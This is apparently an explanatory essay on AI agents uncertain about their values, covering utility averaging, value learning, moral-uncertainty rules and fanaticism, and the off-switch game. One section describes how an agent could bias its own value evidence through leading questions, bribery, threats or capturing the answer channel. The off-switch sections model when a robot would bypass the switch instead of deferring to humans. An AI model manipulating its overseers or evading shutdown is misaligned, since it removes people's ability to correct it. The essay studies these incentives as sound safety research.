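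*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a 2019 reply to Armstrong's earlier posts, gives reason to doubt that averaging solves the problem. If optimising a utility function that is not quite right is dangerous, optimising an average of several such functions may be too, because the average is also not quite right. It may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but it could still fail just as badly.

The reply also points out that giving a function some probability doesn't guarantee that the chosen plan will satisfy it at all. Suppose the true function has probability 0.4, two wrong ones have 0.3 each, and every function runs from 0 to 1. A plan that is perfect by the true function and worthless by the others averages 0.4. A plan that is worthless by the true function and perfect by both others averages 0.6, so the agent chooses it. Only a probability above one half guarantees that the chosen plan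 has any value by the true function. In practice the candidates would probably overlap, because they all fit the same evidence about what people want.

Armstrong answered that this worst case assumes a true function that is roughly linear in resources. If people regard losing something essential as a disaster, the true function should give that outcome a very low value. With a value of −2 instead of 0, the second plan's average falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the agent rejects it. The reply's author agreed that extra information of this kind helps, but wasn't sure it could remove the problem completely.

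Armstrong worked out a fuller version in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). Some features of the world are good in proportion to their amount, while others, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary for anything to have value. Suppose an agent knows that three of ten features are necessary but doesn't know which three. If it sacrifices one of the ten, it has a 30 percent chance of destroying all value, so the average value across its possible utility functions falls by 30 percent. It will therefore refuse to sacrifice any feature for a small gain. But if sacrificing one would double the amount of everything else, the average rises to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times its previous level, and the agent accepts the 30 percent chance of destroying all value.

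Armstrong's general defence of averaging is that any specific reason to fear it is information a designer can add to the average. For example, a designer who finds the 30 percent gamble unacceptable can give its bad outcome a lower number. This works for problems somebody has thought of. He admits there may be others, and that the agent will do great damage if its designers omit an essential feature or put it in the wrong category.

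### Paying to learn before acting

The derivation of V assumed fixed probabilities. If the agent can learn more about which utility function is right, uncertainty changes its behaviour even when utilities are linear.

With the same 100 units of metal and utility linear in the amount, acting at once yields 60 on average. If the agent first learns which good matters, it can put all the metal into that good and be sure of 100, so it would give up as many as 40 units to find out. The agent with square-root utilities would give up as many as 48, although it already hedges. An agent that was certain that paperclips were what mattered would give up none.

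Less reliable evidence is worth less. An adviser who is right 80 percent of the time raises the linear agent's average from 60 to 80, so the advice is worth 20 units. An adviser who is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing to this agent, because even if he recommends staples, the two goods become equally likely to be the one it values, and it has no reason to change its plan. The agent with square-root utilities would still adjust its split a little, so any informative adviser is worth something to it.

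An agent in doubt about its values has more reason to wait when its actions are harder to undo. Suppose waiting for the answer uses up 10 units of metal, and acting now means making 100 paperclips and melting them down later if the answer turns out to be staples. If melting recovers half the metal, acting now yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 on average, and waiting yields 90. If melting recovers more than three-quarters of the metal, the agent should start at once.

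Averaging over possible utility functions doesn't make an agent cautious about gathering resources. An agent that expects to learn soon whether paperclips are good or bad has a reason to get control of the paperclip factories first, because control will be useful either way.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed building AI systems that learn in this way. Daniel Dewey's starting point, according to the reference article *Value learning*, was a criticism of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect a reward signal that may be a poor proxy for what people value. He suggested giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities. The agent considers every complete record h of what it might do and observe, and chooses the act a that maximises

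Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) U(h),

where the inner sum runs over all the utility functions in the pool. The agent judges each possible future by the probabilities it would have after living through it. A future in which it asks, hears "staples" and makes 100 staples therefore counts as 100, not as the 40 it would score by today's probabilities.

Economists studied a similar idea in the 1970s, when Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot published models in which people learn an unknown feature of their own utility function from experience. In the AI version, a designer must supply both the pool of possible utility functions and the rule P(U | h), which specifies what counts as evidence about values. If the rule is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong values and become confident in them.

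### A theorem on refining one's values

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, under conditions that usually hold when nobody else reacts to what the agent learns. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart for learning about values. Their agent learns by looking more closely at the act it already rates highest and seeing more than one way to carry it out, not by weighing rival utility functions.

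They illustrate this with an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange. If they divide it, one person's gain seems to be the other's loss. On reflection, the arborist realises that he wants the seeds and the baker realises that she wants the rind. Dividing the orange can now mean giving him all the seeds and her all the rind, which is better for both than half the orange each.

The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The agent's present valuation of the act must equal the average valuation it expects to have after reflection. The agent must also give a positive probability to finding that the two versions differ in value. Under these assumptions, reflecting first has a strictly higher expected value than acting at once.

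Suppose an agent values an act at 10. It thinks there is a 50% chance that reflection will reveal two equally likely versions of the act, worth 14 and 6, and a 50% chance that both versions will be worth 10. The average is still 10, as the first assumption requires. But after reflecting, the agent can choose the better version, so it expects a value of 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12. The proof generalises this, because the larger of two different numbers is always above any weighted average of them.

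Reflection can also resolve conflicts between values that an agent cannot weigh against each other, such as honesty and compassion, by revealing an act that is better in both respects. London and Mohseni show that this has a positive probability whenever the agent's expectations allow for such an act, but they don't claim it will usually happen.

The theorem assumes that reflection involves no loss of utility. If each round instead involves a fixed loss and yields less than the last, London and Mohseni show that the agent should keep reflecting until the next round's expected gain is smaller than the loss. With expected gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and a loss of 0.4 per round, it should reflect three times and then act. London and Mohseni leave open what happens when the losses are uncertain, and whether similar results hold in other versions of decision theory.

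London and Mohseni describe the rational procedure as "refine, then maximize". This postpones maximising but doesn't limit how far the agent goes once it starts. The theorem also applies to agents that are certain of their values. A paperclip machine could divide the act "run the factory" into a fast setting and a slow one, and by the same proof, it should expect more paperclips. The result gives any agent a reason to look more closely at its options. Whether doing so brings the agent closer to what people care about depends on which distinctions matter to it.

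### When nothing more is worth learning

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented that Armstrong's example assumes the robot can never learn which square matters. If it could, finding out first would almost always be better than committing to the likelier square or to the average. Armstrong agreed. But an agent that can learn nothing more is in the same position as the robot.

An agent may reach that point while it still has doubts. Suppose the linear agent with the metal consults advisers who are independent and each right 80 percent of the time. It starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 for paperclips, and each recommendation of paperclips multiplies the odds by four. After two such recommendations the odds are 24 to 1, or 96 percent. Even a perfectly reliable answer is now worth at most 4 units. One more ordinary adviser is worth nothing, because the odds would still be 6 to 1 for paperclips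 if he disagreed. Three more, consulted together, are worth about 1.3 units. If consulting them takes more than that, the agent puts all 100 units into paperclips, though it still sees a 4 percent chance that they are the wrong choice.

If returns diminish, the remaining doubt still has some influence. At 24 to 1, the agent with square-root utilities would put about 0.2 units into staples. But it would hedge this much with a fixed utility function too, and it no longer has the caution that came from expecting to learn.

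A more capable agent has more at stake, so each piece of evidence is worth more to it. But it can also collect evidence faster and with less effort, which could end the period of caution early. The period may also be short if nothing the agent could observe would settle the question, as with some moral doubts, because it would gain nothing by waiting for evidence.

### Agents that influence their own evidence

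So far, the evidence has come from advisers whose answers the agent does not try to influence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists some ways a capable agent could change those answers. The agent could ask whoever is likely to give a convenient answer, or ask when people are tired. It could also use leading questions. In the trolley problem, for example, people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing a person in front of the train, so an agent could choose whichever version favoured the answer it wanted. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and answer its own questions.

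An agent would do this if it stood to gain more from one answer than another, and Armstrong's example shows how this can be true even of an agent that is uncertain about its utility function. The agent gives equal probability to two utility functions, one that values only cakes and one that values only deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask people which function is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

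A careless design evaluates asking by the agent's present values. After asking, the agent will either bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5, or cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, less than the 1.5 it expects from causing three deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask. A better design judges each future by the values the agent would hold in that future, as in the formula above. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

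This remedy fails if the agent can predict the answer. If it predicts that people will say "cake", asking leads to one cake and a utility of 1, while not asking leaves its values evenly divided and yields 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would make sacrifices to get the answer.

Ordinary evidence about facts doesn't create this temptation. Someone who knows that tomorrow's test will confirm a hypothesis should believe it today, and no honest test will raise her confidence on average. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". Under it, no act may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give any utility function. An agent that already knows people will say "cake" must value cakes now, so it gains nothing by not asking.

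This requirement still isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one good or one of the other, doesn't know which is easier to make, and expects people to say that the right good is the harder one. Their answer favours neither cakes nor deaths on average, so it satisfies the requirement. But hearing it would lower the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so the agent would avoid hearing it. Armstrong therefore strengthens the requirement so that it holds given any fact about the world. He adds that nobody knows how to build such an agent in general, and that the condition may be too strict to be useful.

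Whether an agent meets the requirement depends on how its updating rule treats people's answers. If its target is already written down, like the function in Alexander's sealed envelope, a bribed witness's answer is no evidence about it. An agent that understood this would ignore the answer and have no reason to offer the bribe. The agent has an incentive to bribe people when the rule treats their answer as settling what is right, however the agent obtained it. A designer may find it hard to avoid such a rule where people have no definite utility function for the agent to discover, because what they say they want may depend partly on how the agent asks.

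Armstrong also describes a simpler agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from utility function u to utility function v, the designer's formula subtracts the utility it expects from v and adds the utility it would have expected from u. If it would have expected 60 from u and expects 50 from v, the formula adds 10. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing or causing the change.

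Indifference removes the motive to manipulate people, but also the motive to learn. The uncertain agent with the metal would have given up 40 units for a reliable answer, while the indifferent agent would give up none. Until someone changes its values, the indifferent agent maximises its current utility function as if that function were permanent, so it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain in what it values now.

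## When one set of values outweighs all the others

When an agent averages over possible utility functions, the weight of each one depends on its probability and on how much is at stake if it is right. A very unlikely function can therefore outweigh all the others if its stakes are high enough.

Suppose a donor is 99 percent confident that only saving lives matters, and on that view giving all her money to bednets is worth 1. Her remaining 1 percent of confidence is in a religion that says only saving souls matters, and on that view giving everything to missionaries is worth 1,000. The bednets have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the missionaries 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If she maximises expected value, she gives everything to the missionaries, although she is almost certain that this will achieve nothing. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant,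 2025) describes a similar donor, who has hardly any faith in the religion but accepts that, if it were true, saving a soul would be worth astronomically more than saving a life.

Uncertainty has made this donor a fanatic in the decision theorist's sense, meaning that a small probability of a huge payoff decides what she does, and she spends as a single-minded maximiser would. Diminishing returns led the agent with the metal to hedge, but they make this donor hedge very little. Even if value rises with the square root of the money spent, she gives less than 1 unit to bednets.

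### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Philosophers call the donor's rule maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness, weighting each theory by one's credence, or degree of belief, in it.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this rule for cases where the average can be calculated. In one example, Susan has three options and is evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Option A is fine if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way. If "fine" is 0, "slightly wrong" is −1 and "extremely wrong" is −100, B has an expected choiceworthiness of −1, and A and C have −50 each. Because of her moral doubt,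 Susan should choose the cautious option, B, just as Jill should choose the drug that she knows is not the best.

They also argue that moral and factual doubt should be treated the same way, because people can't always tell them apart. Someone may wonder whether chickens are persons without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It is hard to believe that she must find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

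The rule has stranger results when one theory's stakes are far higher than the others'. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) imagines an agent with a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, on which one act is worth 10 and another 5. The agent has a credence of 0.00001 in a second theory, on which the first act is worth 5 and the other 1,000,000. The expected totals are about 10 and 15, so under the rule the agent should choose the second act, even though it is 99.999 percent sure that this act is worse.

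Infinite stakes cause a further problem. Some moral theories forbid lying or killing absolutely, and a natural way to represent this is to make the forbidden act infinitely bad. But a person may also have some credence in a theory on which the same act is infinitely good. The act's expected choiceworthiness is then undefined, as it will be for practically every act. MacAskill and his co-authors admit that their rule fails unless this problem is solved. Baker points out that mathematicians have number systems in which infinite quantities can be added and subtracted in the ordinary way. Using one would make the totals comparable again, but theories with infinite stakes would then outweigh all those with finite stakes.

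### Putting theories on a common scale

The donor also assumes that the 1 and the 1,000 are on the same scale. Multiplying all of a theory's values by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks options, including gambles. If she had written the religion's stakes as 1 instead of 1,000, the totals would have been 0.99 for bednets and 0.01 for missionaries.

Sometimes two theories have enough in common to fix a shared scale. A person who is sure that welfare matters, but unsure whether beauty does too, can treat a unit of welfare as equally valuable either way. Many pairs of theories lack this common ground. Utilitarians add up everyone's well-being, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for the worse off. MacAskill and colleagues show that assuming the two theories agree on the value of saving a life leads to inconsistent exchange rates between them. Suppose a drug gives a patient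 nine more years, and prioritarian value is the square root of years lived. For a patient aged 16, the gain is 9 units to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian. For a patient aged 64, the gains are 9 and about 0.54. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and almost 17 in the second.

The choice of common point can reverse which theory is fanatical. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is nearly certain of utilitarianism but has a small credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, the lie is infinitely bad on the absolutist view, and Doug must let ten people die. If they agree instead on how bad a lie is, utilitarianism has the higher stakes, because to a utilitarian ten lives matter far more than a lie, and Doug should lie. MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more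 natural but aren't sure of it, and they show that even a little credence in the second justifies the lie.

Their general solution is that choiceworthiness is a real quantity, like mass, which every moral theory assigns to acts on one universal scale. A theory and a copy of it with all its values multiplied by a thousand are therefore different theories, and a person must divide her credence between them. This makes comparisons between theories meaningful but adds a new source of fanaticism. Suppose a person gives probability 1/2 to a version with 2 units at stake, 1/4 to a version with 4, 1/8 to a version with 8, and so on forever. Each version adds 1 to the expected stakes, so the total is infinite.

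### Equalising variance

For theories that have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues propose constructing one by variance normalisation. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and equals the average squared distance from their mean. The agent rescales each theory's values so that their variance across the options is 1, then maximises expected choiceworthiness as before. On the donor's two options, the first view's values are 1 and 0, and the religion's are 0 and 1,000. After rescaling, the gap between the options is 2 on both views. Bednets then score 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and missionaries 0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

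The aim is to give equal influence to theories in which the agent has equal credence. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on the choice. If we plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it assigns to the options, its distance from the nearest such theory is proportional to the square root of its variance. Theories with equal variance are therefore equally far from having no influence.

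Ted Lockhart earlier suggested equalising the gap between the best and worst options instead. MacAskill and colleagues object to this with the case of Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has a 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a utilitarianism whose values run from 10 billion lives in agony to 10 billion lives saved. Giving the two theories equal ranges over all possible choices makes a single lie about as bad as the 10 billion lives in agony. She should then tell the truth even if her credence in the ban is one in a hundred million. Equalising variance reduces the weight of the ban, because a theory that sorts all acts into "forbidden" and "allowed" has a large variance for its range.

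Baker objects that normalisation removes differences in stakes that ought to count. Someone might be evenly divided between Peter Singer's view that we must make large sacrifices to help the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. Her choice matters enormously if Singer is right but hardly at all if Dudeism is. She should surely spend much more on the poor than on bowling, but normalisation gives the two views equal weight.

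The result also depends on which options the agent includes. Suppose it has a credence of 0.51 in a theory that values A at 1 and B at 0, and 0.49 in a theory that reverses those values. After normalisation it chooses A. Adding an option C, worth 0 on the first theory and 0.5 on the second, makes the normalised gap between A and B 2.12 on the first theory and 2.45 on the second. The agent then switches to B, even though C is worse than B on the second theory and only equal to it on the first. Normalising over all possible options would avoid this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are infinitely many of them and no obvious way to decide how much each should count.

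### Remedies from decision theory

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply to the charge of fanaticism that the problem isn't specific to morality. Anyone who maximises expected value also faces it when uncertain about facts, and they say that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker argues that moral uncertainty undermines each of the leading solutions.

One remedy is to put an upper limit on value, but an agent can't assume that every moral theory has such a limit, because some don't. On a theory where each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, there is no limit to how good the world can be, and any credence in such a theory brings the problem back.

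The agent could instead apply the limit itself, by converting choiceworthiness into a utility that never exceeds 100. In Baker's case with the million units, the moderate act then scores 9.97 and the other about 5, so the fanatical result disappears. Baker considers this a plausible response, but it works less well when stakes are high on both sides. If one theory has 100,000 units at stake and another has 10,000, both convert to about 100. An agent with credence 0.49 in the first theory and 0.51 in the second will follow the second, even though the first has ten times as much at stake. The agent should also be unsure whether a limit is appropriate at all. If it isn't, a theory with infinite stakes makes the choice infinitely important, so the agent faces the same lopsided gamble when deciding whether to apply a limit. Baker leaves open how to settle such doubts. Some philosophers would say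 that the agent should follow the correct decision theory even if it doesn't know which one that is.

Risk aversion only raises the stakes at which one set of values outweighs the others. Suppose the donor squares the probability of success before multiplying, so that 1 percent counts as 0.01 percent. She now prefers bednets, but she would switch to the missionaries if the religion's stakes rose above 9,801 units. Only a rule that treats small enough probabilities as zero can prevent this however high the stakes are. The result of applying such a rule depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities, since a 1 percent risk can also be described as a thousand separate risks of one in 100,000. Small risks that the agent ignores one at a time can also add up to a near certainty.

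Another proposal is for the agent to ignore any claim it knows to be false, even if its credence in that claim isn't quite zero. This might work against a stranger who promises astronomical rewards in exchange for a wallet. But Baker doubts that anyone knows that all high-stakes moral theories are false. Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, held that certain acts are absolutely forbidden. And if an agent rejects a theory because its stakes are a million times too high, it would also have rejected one with very slightly lower stakes. Somewhere along this series, such a judgement would be wrong, so near the boundary it is too unreliable to count as knowledge.

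### Accepting fanaticism

The best defence of the donor is that every way of avoiding her conclusion has consequences that are also hard to accept. Suppose it is always worth lowering the probability of success by 1 percent of its current value in return for a large enough increase in the prize. If the first option is to save one life for certain, 1,146 such exchanges lead to a chance of less than one in 100,000 of saving some enormous number of lives. Anyone who accepts every exchange must prefer this gamble to saving one life for certain, unless she is willing to prefer B to A and C to B but not C to A.

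To avoid this, she must sometimes refuse a lower chance of a larger prize, however large that prize is. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, show that a limit on utility has this effect. For example, if saving n lives has a utility of n / (n + 1,000,000), she would rather save 100 million lives with probability p than save any larger number, even billions more, with the slightly lower probability 0.99p.

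Another argument starts from what is good for each person. Suppose there are 1,000 people and two policies. The first gives an extra year of life to one person, chosen at random. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving everyone an extra year and a day, and otherwise does nothing. Each person is equally likely to benefit under either policy but would gain more under the second, so everyone has reason to prefer it. Yet the second policy gives up a certain benefit for a 0.1 percent chance of a huge one, and the same reasoning works with a billion people. The argument supports only a weak form of fanaticism, since even someone who cares about average welfare and thinks there is a limit to how well any one life can go could accept it. Wilkinson and others discuss related arguments about separate groups of people, which support a stronger conclusion.

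Fanatics have problems with consistency too. In the St Petersburg game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is 2 lives saved if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who counts every life equally and maximises expected value therefore prefers a ticket to any prize it could win. Whatever she wins, she would give up some of it to play again. Agents like this sometimes make a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another series available to them, and they will give something up to avoid information.

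Both sides therefore have to accept something implausible, and I don't think fanaticism about lives is clearly the worse choice. But these arguments concern benefits to people, which are all measured in the same units. They apply to the donor only if there is a fact about how many lives a soul is worth. She could be a fanatic about the number of lives saved and still deny that the religion's 1,000 corresponds to any amount on her own scale. If she did accept fanaticism about moral theories, then, as Baker observes, finding the theory with the highest stakes would become a priority, which would take her out of philosophy and into comparative religion and mysticism.

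### Giving each theory a share

Other rules avoid fanaticism by not adding up stakes. The simplest is to follow whichever theory one finds most likely, but its advice depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under this rule, she should kill. Suppose she then learns that her utilitarianism was two slightly different versions, each with a credence of 0.3. The theory that forbids killing is now the one she finds most likely, so she should not kill, even though both versions of utilitarianism still favour killing and nothing relevant to the case has changed.

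In a moral parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates debate, bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide. Splitting a theory into versions that agree doesn't change the outcome, because their delegates vote together.

Under proportional division, each theory controls a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that some large donors already divide their giving roughly this way. Their own proposal starts with the same division, then lets an imaginary representative of each theory trade with the others. The representatives make a deal only if it is better for all of them than spending their own shares. If several deals qualify, the agent picks the one that maximises the product of the representatives' gains, a solution John Nash proposed in 1950.

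The donor example tests how each rule handles a divisible resource, the 100 units. To test them on an indivisible choice, suppose a runaway trolley will kill two people unless someone pushes George in front of it. The agent has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that requires pushing him and 0.9 in one that forbids it.

| Rule | The donor's 100 units | Pushing George |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, common scale | 100 to missionaries | push if the 10 percent theory's stakes are over nine times higher |
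| Expected choiceworthiness, equal variance | 100 to bednets | don't push |
| Parliament, majority vote, no trading | 100 to bednets | don't push |
| Proportional division | 99 to bednets, 1 to missionaries | no answer |
| Bargaining from proportional shares | 99 to bednets, 1 to missionaries | a 10 percent chance of pushing, or don't push |

Bargaining has two entries for George because Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two versions. In one, a lottery picks which theory decides, and each theory's chance of being picked equals the agent's credence in it. In the other, the agent takes the option most likely to win the lottery. One of the three authors finds it plausible to let chance decide whether George dies, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

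Bargaining improves on simple division when the shares would work against each other. Suppose a donor is evenly divided between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anybody is bad. If she gives 50 units to fertility treatment and 50 to contraception, the effects cancel out. Spending all 100 units on bednets has a value of, say, 3 on both theories, compared with 10 on each theory for spending them all on its favourite cause. Representatives of the two theories would therefore agree to spend everything on bednets, which gives each of them 3 instead of 0. The theories don't need a common scale, because the best deal is the one that maximises the product of their gains, and multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies that product by ten for every possible deal. Enormous stakes therefore don't give a theory more influence.

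A deal can also settle an indivisible choice. For example, an agent might be evenly divided between the view that canaries matter as much as giraffes and the view that they matter less. A flood threatens giraffes and canaries in two mine shafts. Blocking one shaft saves the giraffes, which is worth 10 on both views. Blocking the other saves the canaries, which is worth 20 on the first view and 5 on the second. Tossing a coin to choose a shaft has an expected value of 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both shafts alone saves some animals of each kind and is worth 16 and 8, so the representatives of both views prefer it to the toss.

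The outcome of bargaining depends heavily on what happens if the representatives fail to agree. With proportional shares as the fallback, the religion controls 1 of the first donor's 100 units. If the fallback were that nobody spends anything, the product of gains would be highest at an even split, and the religion would get 50 units on a credence of 1 percent. The number of representatives also matters. If the religion had two sects that wanted the same thing, each with its own representative, the product would be highest when missionaries got about 67 units. The same distortion can arise with proportional shares whenever there is a gain to divide. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt use a different form of Nash's solution, which can correct this by weighting each theory's gain by the agent's credence.

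Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that the result depends on how many choices the agent considers together. Suppose Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund the homeless or work against human extinction. She is evenly divided between a utilitarian theory, on which the funding decision matters much more, and common-sense morality, on which the decision about killing matters much more. If the theories' representatives bargain over both decisions at once, each gives way on the one that matters less to it, and Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction. If they take the decisions separately, neither has anything to trade, and each decision is a toss-up. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should consider every plan she is capable of deciding on now. That seems right for Jenny, but it means two agents with the same beliefs may have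 to act differently because one can plan further ahead.

### What restraint costs a powerful agent

More power can make the problem of fanaticism worse. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in a theory on which the value of resources rises with their square root, and 0.01 in one on which every unit counts equally. With 100 units, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness gives everything to the likelier theory. Once the likelier theory has 2,450 units, however, a further unit adds more expected value if it goes to the other one. The table shows what happens when the agent has a million units and the two theories share a scale:

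| Rule | Units to the 99 percent theory | Units to the 1 percent theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2,450 | 997,550 | 10,025 |
| Proportional shares, with or without bargaining | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,085 |
| Majority vote | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990 |

Maximising expected choiceworthiness therefore doesn't restrain a powerful agent if any theory it takes seriously sets no limit on value. Its behaviour becomes more extreme as its resources grow. Proportional shares do restrain it, because a theory with a credence of 1 percent gets only 1 percent of the resources, however high its stakes. On this scale, sharing the resources loses almost nine-tenths of the expected value. Someone who denies that the theories share a scale will not regard this as a loss, but sharing can be wasteful in more ordinary cases too. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a donor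 with a credence of 0.6 in a theory that deworming children does five times as much good as soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory that the reverse is true. Giving everything to deworming has an expected value of 340, while a split of 60 to 40 has 308.

A majority vote prevents a theory with a small credence from taking over, but it lets a theory with 51 percent of the delegates decide everything. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.49 that some animals matter morally, and it can slightly benefit one person by doing those animals massive harm. Unless the minority has something to trade, the majority will vote for the harm. Equalising variance gives the same result when the only options are to do the harm or not.

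Proportional shares don't give unlikely theories a veto either. If the representative of the theory with 99 percent probability wants to use its 990,000 units in a way that destroys what the other theory values, the other representative can only offer some of its own 10,000 units to persuade it not to.

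## Whether uncertainty makes an agent defer to people

An agent that is unsure of its objective can also leave the decision to someone who knows more, as the machine with the sealed envelope does. Researchers model such an agent with an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a machine share one payoff but only the human knows what it depends on.

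### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an act whose value to a human is U, which may be positive or negative. The human knows U, but the robot has only a set of probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can bypass the off switch and act, which is worth U.
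- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the act and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

The expected value of acting is E[U], the average of U over the robot's probabilities. A human who always judges correctly allows the act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0, with an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0, the expected value of waiting can't be less than that of acting or stopping. Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the act might help but might also do harm.

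Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

E[max(U, 0)] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. If the mean is 1, acting is worth 1 on average. At a standard deviation of 2, the robot sees a 31 percent chance that the act is harmful, and waiting is worth about 1.40. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of harm is about 2 percent and waiting is worth about 1.004. At 0.25, the robot gains only about two millionths of a unit by waiting. The incentive to defer fades as the robot grows sure, and a robot that is certain of U gains nothing from deferring even to a perfect judge.

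The robot waits because it can learn from the human's decision whether U is positive, just as an agent unsure whether to make paperclips or staples would consult an adviser. This requires the robot to treat her decision as evidence about U. If it instead treated being switched off as a random event with probability p, whatever the value of U, waiting would be worth (1 − p) × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and stopping.

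### When people make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They model human error by assuming that people are more likely to decide wrongly when less is at stake. With normally distributed beliefs, the gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is then

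σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

The effect of error is easier to calculate if the human perceives U plus a normally distributed error and allows the act whenever the total is positive. If τ is the standard deviation of her error and s² = σ² + τ², waiting is worth μ Φ(μ/s) + (σ²/s) φ(μ/s). With a mean of 1, so that acting is worth 1, the values of waiting are:

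| Standard deviation of the human's error | Uncertain robot (σ = 2) | Confident robot (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.004 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The uncertain robot defers even to someone whose errors are as large as its own uncertainty. The confident robot acts without waiting for a human whose errors are only half as large as its own uncertainty, because she sometimes stops acts that are almost certainly good. If she correctly combined the robot's estimate with her own perception, waiting for her decision would never be worse than acting without it.

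In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the assumptions that the robot's beliefs are normally distributed and that human error takes a particular form. They show that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting if the harm the human would prevent by stopping bad acts is greater than the benefit she would lose by stopping good ones.

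Suppose an act has a 90 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 percent chance of being worth −20. Acting is then worth 7 on average. If a lax supervisor allows every good act but catches only half the bad ones, waiting is worth 8, so the robot would defer. If a nervous supervisor catches every bad act but also stops a quarter of the good ones, waiting is worth only 6.75, so the robot would act without waiting.

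Designers can't make a robot both deferential and useful just by making it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer to people but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

In the original game, the robot's beliefs about U are simply given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a stage in which the robot forms them. The human first sends a message listing some of her choices, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The robot uses this list to estimate her utility function, together with its uncertainty about that function. It then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep to her usual one or ask her. Their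 results are:

| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is certain of her utility function | deferring is no worse than the alternatives | the robot never defers |
| Robot is uncertain | the robot always defers | it depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty |

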